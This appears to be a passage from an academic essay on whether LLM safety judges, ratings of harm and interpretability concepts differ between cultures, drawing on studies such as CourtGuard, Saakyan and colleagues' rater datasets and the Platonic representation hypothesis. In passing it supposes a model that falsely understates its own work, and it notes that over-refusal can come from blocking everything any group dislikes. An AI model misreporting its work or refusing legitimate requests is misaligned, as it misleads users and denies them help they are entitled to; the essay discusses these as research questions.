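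Weng and colleagues also reworded the policies without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from". Three people checked that each new version was equivalent. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that change when the same model rereads the same text. These extra changes are measurement error, because the standard stayed the same. Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond about as strongly to new wording as to new standards. Their figures hardly support this, since the smallest effect of a new standard (32%) was over three times the largest effect of new wording. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes from rewording, although 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases where only the wording differed.

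A supposed error can also be a difference in policy. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a judge that works in several steps. A program retrieves the policy passages relevant to a response, one language model writes an argument that the response is unsafe, another writes a defence, and a third decides. When they compared the judge's verdicts with the labels in existing benchmarks, they found some responses labelled safe that they thought should be labelled unsafe. One explained how to treat diabetes with a mixture of cinnamon and raw egg. They changed its label to unsafe because a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, forbids presenting false information as fact.

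They describe the new label as the correct one. That is right if the people who labelled the benchmark were supposed to apply the MLCommons policy. If those labellers were only looking for help with crimes, their label was correct by their own standard. The example is still poor evidence of a difference between cultures, because hardly any society would want people with diabetes to rely on cinnamon.

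Suleymanov and colleagues also ran their judge with two sets of policies on one benchmark of 300 responses. With the MLCommons policy alone, it agreed with the benchmark's labels 84.0% of the time. When they added OpenAI's usage policies, agreement rose to 88.7%, so at least 14 verdicts changed. They take this to mean that a broader policy makes the judge more accurate. It might equally mean that the labelers' idea of harm was closer to the combined policies than to the MLCommons policy alone. Some of the change may also be chance, because the language models they used can give different answers on different runs.

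Two policies can also conflict outright. Suppose a user asks whether a one-party state should hold competitive elections, and a chatbot argues that it should, without calling for violence. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from the American company Meta, uses 14 categories of unsafe content. None clearly covers this answer, since the elections category is about false or misleading information. Chinese regulators use a different list, which begins with violations of socialist core values, and a judge who applied it would presumably block the answer.

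Each judge could be applying its own policy correctly, so this is a real disagreement about what a chatbot may do. The disagreement is between institutions, and Chinese and American readers might not divide in the same way.

A fixed policy can still leave the standard for judging content open. Meta's list forbids content that encourages non-violent crimes, but the wording that Suleymanov and colleagues reproduce does not specify whose laws define a crime. In a country that punishes insults to its monarch, someone who asks for a joke about the king to post online is asking for help with a crime. A judge has to decide which country's law applies before applying the category, and two judges who decide differently can reach different verdicts under the same policy wording.

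### Classifiers that read the policy

Developers used to train a safety classifier on examples of harm, so its standard stayed fixed until they retrained it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy that the user supplies each time it runs, and CourtGuard works similarly. If such a classifier could apply any policy equally well, that would be strong evidence for the neutralist, because engineers could build one classifier for every society and let each write its own policy P.

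There is some evidence that this works. Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and tested the two classifiers on 100 edits, without training either for the task. Both got 90 right. The ordinary model that OpenAI's classifier is based on got 86, so it already had most of that classifier's ability. They also gave CourtGuard European rules on privacy and copyright, and a legal expert agreed with it in 31 of 33 cases.

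A policy can even include how serious different errors are. Under the MLCommons rules given to gpt-oss-safeguard, the model must assume good intentions in ambiguous cases, except those involving the sexual exploitation of children. This is in effect an instruction about which mistake to risk, the judgment that Rudner thought scientists could not avoid. Another society could reverse the instruction without changing the classifier.

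A policy that permits what a classifier has learned to forbid, or forbids what it has learned to permit, is a harder test than rules about vandalism, which do not contradict anything a language model has learned about harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes such cases for images, including a picture that one cultural policy allows and another, with stricter taboos, forbids. Existing classifiers often applied a general idea of unsafe content or failed to follow the policy they were given. A classifier trained for this task usually changed its verdict when the policy changed.

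*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) suggests that a policy may have so little effect because the judge starts with an estimate from its safety training and merely adjusts it after reading the policy. Suppose its training makes it treat a response as 99 times more likely to be unsafe than safe, and a policy that permits the response shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of ten. The odds are still 9.9 to 1 that the response is unsafe, a probability of about 91%. If the judge had started at even odds, the same policy would have lowered that probability to about 9%.

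If this is how these judges work, they will enforce a policy well where it matches their training or where training gave them no strong tendency. They would serve a society well if its rules resemble those of the companies that trained them, but not if its rules are very different, even though they accept either set of rules as input. The simple thesis would then be false of these tools for now, although conditional claims about a given judge's verdicts under a given policy would still hold. The results from *PolicyShiftGuard* suggest that better training can reduce the problem, but somebody has to choose the policies to train on, and the judges may still enforce a rule badly if nobody anticipated it.

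CourtGuard has an idea of harm built into its scoring. The model that makes the final decision gives a response one to three points for how seriously it breaks the policy, and another one to three for the practical threat it poses. A total of five or six means "unsafe", four means "borderline", and anything lower means "safe". Suppose an official supplies a rule against jokes about the monarch. A joke that plainly breaks the rule would score three for the policy but presumably only one for practical threat, because it doesn't help anyone hurt others. The total is four, so even the rudest joke would be rated only borderline. The official regards the insult itself as the harm, so CourtGuard cannot enforce his rule as he meant it. An engineer could easily drop the second score, but might never learn of the problem without trying a rule like his.

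## Whether judgments of harm differ between cultures

To find out whether judgments of harm differ between cultures, researchers have to show the same material to people in several societies and compare their ratings. A government's ban on jokes about the monarch shows what the government wants, but the people it governs may disagree with it and with one another. Average ratings from two countries will almost never be identical, so researchers also need to compare the gap between them with the disagreement inside each country.

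### Differences between and within countries

Statisticians measure disagreement by its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose people in many countries rate how harmful a joke is. The country averages have a variance of 0.1, and individual ratings have a variance of 0.9 around the average for their own country. The share of the variance that lies between countries is then

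0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%.

The other 90% of the variation is between people from the same country. Suppose one country's average rating is one standard deviation of the country averages (about 0.32) above the overall mean, and another's is equally far below it. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the stricter country will rate the joke higher than a random person from the other country about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if nationality made no difference.

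The majority verdict can differ between countries even when country accounts for only a small share of the variance in judgments of harm. Suppose 55% of people in one country call a joke about a king harmful, and 45% do in another country of the same size. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between the countries is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total. But a majority vote would find the joke harmful in the first country and harmless in the second.

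In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz used three large international surveys to study values in general. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected the strong claim that culture determines people's values. Conformity was the main exception, which may be a reason to expect countries to disagree more about mocking a king than about most subjects. But people who agree that respect is important can still disagree about whether a particular joke is disrespectful.

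### Eight datasets and a map

To find data on judgments of harm, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety datasets whose makers had reported the raters' countries as well as demographics such as age and gender. Only eight qualified: D3, Severity, DICES-990, PRISM, DIVE, CulturalFrames, CREHate and NLPositionality. None of them balanced its raters by culture, age, gender and ethnicity together, and in NLPositionality 97% of the raters came from a single group of countries.

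To group countries by values, Saakyan and colleagues used a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. It has two dimensions:

- **Traditional versus secular:** traditional societies emphasise religion, family ties and deference to authority, while secular ones are more accepting of divorce and abortion.
- **Survival versus self-expression:** survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in others, while self-expression values include tolerance, gender equality and a say in political decisions.

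These two dimensions explain over 70% of the variance *between countries* in the survey's answers. But if only 10% of all variance lies between countries, as in the example of the joke, they account for about 7% of the differences between people.

The map also sorts countries into zones, such as "Confucian" and "African-Islamic", partly by history and religion. The Philippines is in the Latin American zone. Saakyan and colleagues assigned each rater to a zone by country of birth or longest residence when they had that information, and otherwise by nationality or current residence.

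### How much culture explains

A rater might call a text harmful because she is strict or because the text is vile. To separate these, Saakyan and colleagues fitted a *multilevel model*, in which the rating that person i gives to item j is

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + e_ij.

Here β₀ is the overall average, u_i is how much stricter than average the rater is, v_j is how much worse than average the item is, and e_ij is whatever remains. For datasets with yes-or-no ratings, they used a version that predicts the odds of a "yes". They then added each rater's cultural zone to the model. If strictness varies with culture, zones will explain part of the variance in u_i. They also checked whether zones still explained any variance once the model included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

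The table gives the reduction in the unexplained variance between raters. A dagger marks results that chance could easily explain.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Zones alone | Zones added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | stereotypes in AI images | 379 | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| D3 | offensive text | 4,309 | 5.2% | 4.8% |
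| Severity | types of harmful content | 1,416 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| DIVE | safety of AI images | 636 | 2.6% | none† |
| NLPositionality | hate speech | 505 | 1.7%† | 2.1%† |
| PRISM | chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CREHate | toxic text | 1,039 | 0.4%† | 1.1% |

Culture predicted ratings beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets. The average reduction was 4.6% across all eight, but 2.7% without CulturalFrames. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture saw a different set of images, so their ratings may have differed because the image generators produced cruder stereotypes of some cultures than of others.

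These percentages cover only differences in strictness between raters, which are a fraction of all the variation in ratings. In D3, the largest dataset, the total variance is 1.97, of which 0.43 is between raters, 0.43 is between texts, and 1.11 is the remainder. Cultural zones account for 5.2% of the variance between raters, or about 0.02, which is roughly 1% of the total. They also explain about 1% of all variation in DIVE and Severity. Such small effects can still be statistically significant because D3 has about 150,000 ratings, enough to detect even a slight difference reliably.

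In D3, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored texts on average about half a point higher than raters in the Confucian zone, the widest gap between any two zones. But the model implies an even larger gap in strictness between two random raters from the same zone, about 0.7 points on average.

### What the controls remove

The lack of a cultural effect in DIVE after controlling for demographics is weak evidence that culture makes no difference, because ethnicity and culture overlap. Everyone in DIVE lived in Britain or the United States, so their zones depended on where they were born. Birthplace and ethnicity are correlated, so once a model includes ethnicity, birthplace may explain little more, even if upbringing matters.

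The reverse happened in DICES-990, whose raters lived in India or the United States. Asian raters seemed more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe until the model included zones. That difference was then no longer detectable, but the difference between the two countries was large. The apparent effect of ethnicity was probably mostly an effect of country, though the estimates are imprecise because there were only 119 raters.

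Culture can also change how demographics affect ratings of offensiveness. In D3, women rated texts as more offensive than men did in English-speaking countries (by 0.26 points) but less offensive in the Confucian zone (by 0.28). A developer who balanced men and women but recruited only in English-speaking countries would miss this reversal. Saakyan and colleagues found clear evidence of such an effect only in D3, which was also the only dataset with balanced ages and genders within each zone.

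### Different reactions to different content

The 1% probably underestimates culture's influence, because the model gives each zone a single adjustment for all items. Suppose one society rates insults to religion at 3 and insults to gay people at 1, and another does the opposite. Both average 2, so the model would show no effect of culture, although the two societies disagree about every item. Their disagreement would be included in the remainder, which is more than half of the total in D3.

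Saakyan and colleagues' second analysis avoids this by taking one item at a time. It divides countries into four quadrants by which side of each dimension they fall on. An item is *culturally sensitive* if a majority in exactly one quadrant would, more likely than not, call it unsafe. One such item in D3 was a comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries objected, and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. These counts imply a 98.4% probability that most people in the first quadrant would object and a 0.2% probability that most people in the second would. The probability that only the first would is therefore 0.984 × 0.998, or 98%.

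In most of the datasets, about 10% of the items that at least two quadrants rated were culturally sensitive. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes this as 10% of *unsafe* items.) The figure falls to about 3% if the required probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and to 0.4% at 0.9.

Some of these items will be due to chance, because the method counts any quadrant with at least three raters. If exactly half the people in each of two quadrants found a comment offensive, and three raters came from each, the method would still label the comment culturally sensitive 22% of the time. Most items had more raters and few divide people so evenly, so the overall rate of chance cases should be far lower. Randomly shuffling the raters among the quadrants and repeating the count would show how many cases to expect from chance.

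General strictness may explain other differences. In D3, 289 of the 485 culturally sensitive items were rated unsafe only by the traditional, survival quadrant, whose raters gave higher scores overall. Any rating above the lowest counted as "unsafe", so a group that tended to call things slightly offensive would be the only one to flag many items, even if it had no distinctive view of any subject.

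However, the definition leaves out some disagreements. It does not count a text as culturally sensitive if two quadrants object to it and two do not, or if three object and one does not. The 10% figure therefore does not show that cultures agree about the other 90%.

### Where people agree

The Severity dataset provides the best evidence of agreement. Raters in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam scored 66 types of harmful content from 0 ("not at all upsetting") to 4 ("extremely upsetting"). The average score was about 3, or "very upsetting". With the cut-off that Saakyan and colleagues used for other datasets, all 66 types counted as unsafe. Even when they raised the cut-off to 3, only two types counted as unsafe in one quadrant but not the others. Americans did, however, give scores about a third of a point lower than raters elsewhere.

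Religion and sexuality are the clearest examples of disagreement. Besides the comment about the Catholic Church, Saakyan and colleagues describe a comment from CREHate that praised Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries considered it harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival countries. Both examples fit the map's predictions, but Saakyan and colleagues chose them as illustrations and say that other divides are harder to explain. They do not report how often each subject divides the quadrants, so the claim that religion and sexuality are especially divisive is plausible but untested here.

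Perhaps people agree about broad types of harm but disagree about particular remarks. For example, nearly everyone might find religious hatred upsetting but disagree about whether an impatient comment about a church is hateful. The datasets mostly concern offence, stereotypes and chatbot conversations, so they provide little evidence about whether societies agree on the dangers of AI systems that escape control.

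### Relative to culture or to the rater

In these datasets, a rater's country predicts her ratings poorly. This is evidence against the view that harm is whatever a culture says it is, because if that were true, raters should mostly agree with their compatriots and disagree with foreigners. A company that calls its model harmless because 50 raters from one country said so might well have got a different answer from 50 other people in the same country.

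In the substitution test, changing the judge often changes the verdict on a text, even when both judges come from the same country. Some of that disagreement is carelessness. But when two careful raters both understand a joke and only one thinks it cruel, they have made different value judgments, which counts against treating "harmless" as a neutral measurement.

Recruiting raters abroad is still worthwhile, because a developer who never asks a group will not learn what only that group objects to. Saakyan and colleagues found that the language models they tested could not reliably replace those raters. They also warn against always siding with the group that objects, since a model that avoided everything any quadrant disliked might refuse too much or censor legitimate speech. A developer who learns that people in one quadrant dislike jokes about the church still has to decide whether to block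 the jokes everywhere, only in those countries, or nowhere.

Differences between cultures may be larger than these figures suggest. People in different countries who rate text online for money are probably more alike than the general populations of those countries, and a country's average can hide large regional differences in customs. A survey that included villagers who have never used a chatbot might find that culture explains a larger share of the variation in judgments, though it might also find more disagreement within each country.

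## Interpretability and whether concepts are universal

Two raters who disagree about whether a joke is harmful may mean different things by "harmful". A language model learns the word from text that millions of people wrote, and researchers can look inside the model for what it learned. If every capable model formed the same concept of harm, engineers in any country could look for that concept. If models form different concepts, a tool that works on one model might give misleading results on another.

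Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in a model's internal activity that is strong whenever the text mocks a king, and she names it "disrespect". Later the model refuses to write a joke about the king, and she explains to a regulator that it refused because the disrespect pattern was strong. A colleague could confirm the pattern but reject the name, and the regulator could accept both the pattern and the name but still find the explanation useless.

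The neutralist's case is strongest for structure, where Dung also made his exception for work on very simple systems. Anyone who runs the researcher's model on the same text will see the same pattern, but a model trained on another country's text might not contain it. Her finding would still be true of her model, though of little use to people studying the other model.

### Features that recur

The *universality hypothesis* holds that different networks form the same internal structures. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed it in *Zoom In* (2020) as one of three "speculative" claims about neural networks. The other two are that a network's basic units are features, and that features connect to form *circuits*, small parts of the network that carry out a recognisable computation.

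Their best example is the curve detector, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to curved lines at a particular angle. Related neurons respond to other angles, and together they cover the full circle. To check their account of how these neurons work, the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They also found curve detectors in four kinds of vision network, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

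Olah and colleagues called this evidence for universality "anecdotal". They pointed out that two features can be active on the same pictures without being the same feature. A detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would both be active on most photographs of dogs. They also did not know whether simple visual features were typical or an exception. Curves look the same in every country, so a network trained on Peruvian photographs would presumably learn to detect them too, but this gives little reason to expect every language model to learn the same concept of an insult.

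### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, the temperature and pressure of a tank of gas are enough to predict most of its effects on things outside the tank, without tracking every molecule. A system that needs to predict those effects will therefore probably learn something like temperature, whoever builds it. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, describes a mathematical version in which these concepts capture *redundant* information, meaning information that is present in many places. Temperature is redundant in this sense because someone can estimate it from any small part of the tank.

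Some harms resemble temperature in that several different observations can each provide evidence of them. If someone is punched, a bruise, a cry of pain or a witness's account is evidence that it happened. But two people can know every word of a joke about a king, the speaker's intention and the king's reaction, and still disagree about whether the joke insults him. Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure whether "human values" is one.

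The hypothesis could also be true even if models don't all learn a single concept of an insult. To predict newspapers from both countries in the king example, a model has to represent what each country regards as an insult. Sufficiently capable models might therefore all learn both concepts. Researchers could then find the same two concepts in all of these models, but a developer would still have to choose which one a model should act on.

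### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a broader claim. A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces inside it, and the network treats two inputs as similar if their lists are similar. The hypothesis is that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network has seen only pictures and another only text. (In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only shadows of real things.)

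To test this, the researchers compared each item's *nearest neighbours*, the items that a network represents as most similar to it. Suppose both networks process a set of pictures with captions. If N_A(i) contains the k nearest neighbours of picture i in the image network, and N_B(i) contains the k nearest neighbours of its caption in the language network, the score for that item is

s_i = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

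If 3 of an item's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, its score is 0.3. The alignment of the two networks (a different sense of the word from "AI alignment") is the average score over all items.

On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 showed strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences.

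They also gave a theoretical argument. Consider a network that learns by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. They prove that in an idealised world its measure of their similarity will be

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Things are similar, on this measure, if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The proof assumes that each event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share either. Pictures and descriptions then have the same probabilities, so networks trained on them learn the same similarities.

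The formula also shows how culture could prevent convergence. Suppose one country enjoys jokes about its king and another punishes them. In both, 1% of newspaper articles mention the king and 2% contain a joke, so if the two were unrelated, 0.02% of articles would have both. In the first country the figure is 0.2%, ten times as many, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. In the second it is 0.002%, a tenth as many, and the logarithm is about −2.3. A network that accurately modeled the first country's newspapers would represent kings and jokes as similar, while one that accurately modeled the second country's would not.

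*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem for another kind of training. Networks that learn from different kinds of data reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data depict the same world and the training pairs connect the same states of that world. Newspapers from two countries may not meet these conditions, even though both countries are on Earth, because editors choose which events to report.

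Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. A reviewer offered a counterexample by asking how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Networks cannot converge if they have access to different information, and the example suggests that political values may be among the hardest things to learn from pictures. Huh and colleagues also point out that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning. Models might therefore resemble one another because their designers had similar aims, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

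### Coarse and fine agreement

Several teams have since checked the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures merely because of their size. Wider layers raise some measures even for unrelated data. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for this, the team shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence in measures of the overall arrangement disappeared.

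After the correction, the networks still had similar nearest neighbours for each item, but not similar distances between items. For example, two networks might both place a cat nearest to other cats but differ in how much closer to it they place a lion than a car. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

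Even this agreement may be mostly about broad categories. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same neighbour in both networks simply because there are few other cars. With millions of items, an image network can find a car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different items. For one pair of networks, the agreement score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of language networks, or of image networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew when the researchers always counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours.

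Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued for 55 language models, including recent ones. Recent models did not become more aligned with vision models as their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests improved. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its alignment with a vision model was 0.66 with clean, detailed captions, compared with 0.46 with Wikipedia captions. Alignment between pictures and text rose above 0.3 with the better captions, while alignment between networks of the same kind reached about 0.5. But these tests used only 1,024 items at a time, so the objection about larger collections remains.

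This evidence therefore suggests that networks broadly agree but probably don't share a single representation. Disputes between cultures depend more on fine distinctions than on broad categories. Readers in two countries will rarely disagree about whether a cartoon is about a king, but they may well disagree about whether it is closer to friendly teasing or to an insult. A score that mainly measures agreement about broad categories will not show this disagreement.

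### Several languages in one model

Comparing languages bears more directly on culture than comparing pictures with text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, while other features tracked which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model produced a synonym in each language. Replacing "small" with "hot" changed the answer to "cold". Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

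Such models may still favour English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They had it translate single words, for example from French to Chinese, and used the model's output stage to read a word from each layer. The middle layers often gave the English word before the later ones gave the Chinese. This suggests that the model's concepts are closer to English than to Chinese, though perhaps it doesn't show that the model translates everything into English first. Lindsey and colleagues likewise found that shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

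Models apparently don't need English to develop representations shared across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even when English was absent or no language dominated. The sharing is incomplete, though. According to the review of earlier work in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), multilingual models have internal components that serve several languages but also diverge between them.

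All this is weak evidence that the concepts are universal. Limited capacity encourages a model trained on several languages to reuse features across them. Its training text also includes translations of the same novels, news reports and software manuals, so a feature that links "small" to "petit" may only reflect how translators pair them. Even separately trained models are not fully independent, because much of their text comes from the same internet. Koepke and colleagues think broad agreement between networks is to be expected when their internet data overlaps.

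Better evidence comes from models that each learned only one language. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared English and Chinese models on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to…", where the answer is "Mary". Models trained separately on each language solved the task with much the same circuit. For grammar that only one language has, such as English past-tense endings, multilingual models used components specific to that language. The shared circuit is good evidence that structure can recur across languages, but it comes from a task that is the same in English and Chinese, and deciding what counts as rude may differ between them.

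### How far people's categories agree

If speakers of different languages divide up the world differently, models that learn from their text may inherit the difference. The classic example is colour. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's *Basic Color Terms* (1969) used data from 98 languages to argue that languages add basic colour words in a partly fixed order. A language with two such words divides light from dark, and one with three adds red. Critics objected that Berlin and Kay had interviewed speakers of only 20 of the languages, most of whom lived near San Francisco and also spoke English. A later survey of 110 unwritten languages still found that colour words tend to cluster around similar colours across languages, though their boundaries often differ.

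Those boundaries can affect how quickly people tell colours apart. Russian has no single basic word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue). *Russian Blues Reveal Effects of Language on Color Discrimination* (Winawer et al., 2007) reports an experiment in which people saw three blue squares and picked which of the lower two matched the one at the top. Russian speakers answered faster when the two shades had different Russian names, but English speakers did not. This advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to rehearse a string of digits, but not when they had to remember a visual pattern, so they were probably using the words to compare the shades. English speakers could see the same differences, so this is an effect on speed rather than on which shades people can distinguish.

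Emotion words vary in a different way. In *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure*, Jackson and colleagues (2019) searched 2,474 languages for words that cover two emotions. In Persian, *ænduh* can mean grief or regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* can mean grief or anxiety. Which emotions shared a word varied considerably between language families, and neighbouring families tended to be more alike. But every family distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much bodily arousal they involve.

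*Cultural Influences on Word Meanings Revealed through Large-Scale Semantic Alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Its method, which resembles the nearest-neighbour score, represented each language's words as lists of numbers learned from text in that language, then checked whether a word's closest neighbours in one language were also close to its translation in another. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best across languages, while words for natural kinds, common actions and human-made objects matched much less well. Words also matched better between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures.

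Lower agreement on natural kinds is surprising if the world supplies the categories, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. But a word's neighbours reflect more than what it refers to. "Dog" might be close to "sofa" in one language and "sheep" in another because people keep dogs for different purposes, even though speakers of both languages would pick out the same animals. The study is therefore good evidence that associations differ, but weaker evidence that people categorise things differently. Language models learn from associations, so these differences may matter more for them than for people, who can also see the animals themselves.

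### Where harm and honesty fall

None of these studies was designed to test moral words. Words like "seven" mean the same thing across languages, presumably because counting works the same way everywhere. Judging by the ratings of harmful content, "harm" is probably more like an emotion word, with a core meaning that is shared and boundaries that vary.

"Honesty" is also partly factual, since people can check whether a statement is false and sometimes whether the speaker knew. Lee, Cameron and colleagues (1997), in *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, asked children aged 7 to 11 to judge characters who lied or told the truth about what they had done. Both groups disapproved of lying about a misdeed. But Chinese children were more favourable than Canadian children towards a character who had done something good and denied it. The researchers attributed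 this difference to the value Chinese culture places on modesty.

This matters for tools that look for dishonesty inside a model. Suppose researchers find a pattern that is strong whenever a model asserts something it represents as false. A user praises the model's work on a report, and the model replies that it barely helped, although it wrote most of the text. The pattern is strong during this reply, and researchers in Canada and China could both confirm that. The name "false assertion" would be accurate in both countries, but people who regard the reply as good manners may reject the name "dishonesty".

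### Naming what researchers find

A large model can have millions of features, too many for people to name by hand. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in a smaller model. GPT-4 read passages marked to show where a neuron was active and wrote a short description, such as "references to movies". It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activity, the higher the description scored. Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement.

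A score like this can rule out an inaccurate label. If a feature labelled "Chinese government alignment" is equally active on statements from the White House, the label is too narrow, and people of any political view can see why. But one language model might label a feature "official Chinese positions" and another might label it "Chinese propaganda". If both labels lead to the same predictions on every passage, they get the same score, even though "propaganda" criticises the text as well as describing it.

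The name matters because most readers will never see the passages. A regulator will probably approve if a developer reports weakening a "propaganda" feature, but may ask why if the same feature is called "official positions". The crosscoder study that labelled a feature in Qwen3 "Chinese government alignment" also labelled one in Meta's Llama "American exceptionalism". Both names describe a political tendency, and comparing models from two countries made both tendencies easier to notice. Someone who examined only Llama might have thought its tendency was the normal way to write about America.

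A neuron can also be hard to name because it responds to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in their vision network that responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. No short name fits it, although its behaviour is definite. A person or language model that has to give it one label might write "cats" and leave out the cars.

Researchers can also start with a concept and look for it in the model. They collect passages that people have labeled harmful or harmless, then train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the labels from the model's internal activity. If raters in one country label jokes about the king harmful and raters in another do not, probes trained on the two sets of labels may find different patterns in the same model. A researcher can claim that a pattern separates the passages one group of raters called harmful from the rest. This claim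 is conditional on that group's labels, and either group can check it. The claim that the pattern is the model's concept of harm is stronger, because the model might contain both groups' concepts, or neither.

Values also influence which concepts researchers look for. Researchers who worry about deception will build probes to detect it, while those more concerned with social harmony might build probes for insults to elders.

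### Causes and satisfying explanations

Once researchers have found a structure in a network and named it, they can test their explanation in two ways. Olah and colleagues contrast user studies, which measure how well an explanation serves people, with natural science, which tests whether a claim about the network is true. Someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. If the prediction fails, the explanation was wrong, even if people liked it.

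People can easily like an explanation that fails such a test. Many tools explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the parts of the picture that supposedly influenced it most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which erased everything the networks had learned. Some tools still highlighted much the same parts of the picture. A user who saw the outline of a bird might have found the explanation convincing both before and after the weights were replaced.

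Satisfaction is also more likely to vary between cultures. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared how an English-language and a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States reported two mass shootings. The English-language reports focused more on the killers' characters, and the Chinese-language ones more on their circumstances. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Mary Carman cite psychological findings like these to argue that people in different societies may want different explanations from AI systems. They reviewed over 200 user studies of such explanations and found that most sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. Most also did not consider relevant cultural differences.

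Their review shows that the conclusions were too broad for the samples, though a study in Kenya might still get the same result as one in Ohio. To find out whether Kenyan users understand an explanation, a developer has to ask some of them, but she does not need them to test whether changing a circuit changes the model's answer.

Even when several explanations pass the causal test, someone must choose which to give people. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan. It would have approved the loan if her income had been $3,000 higher, and also if unemployment in her town had been two points lower. Researchers can confirm both facts by changing one number at a time and running the model again. Mentioning only her income directs attention to what she could do, while mentioning only the town's unemployment directs attention to her circumstances. If the bank's letter has room for only one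 of these facts, the model's mechanism does not determine which to include. Customers in different countries might prefer different explanations, and the woman and the bank might also disagree about which to give.

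## Algorithmic fairness as a precedent

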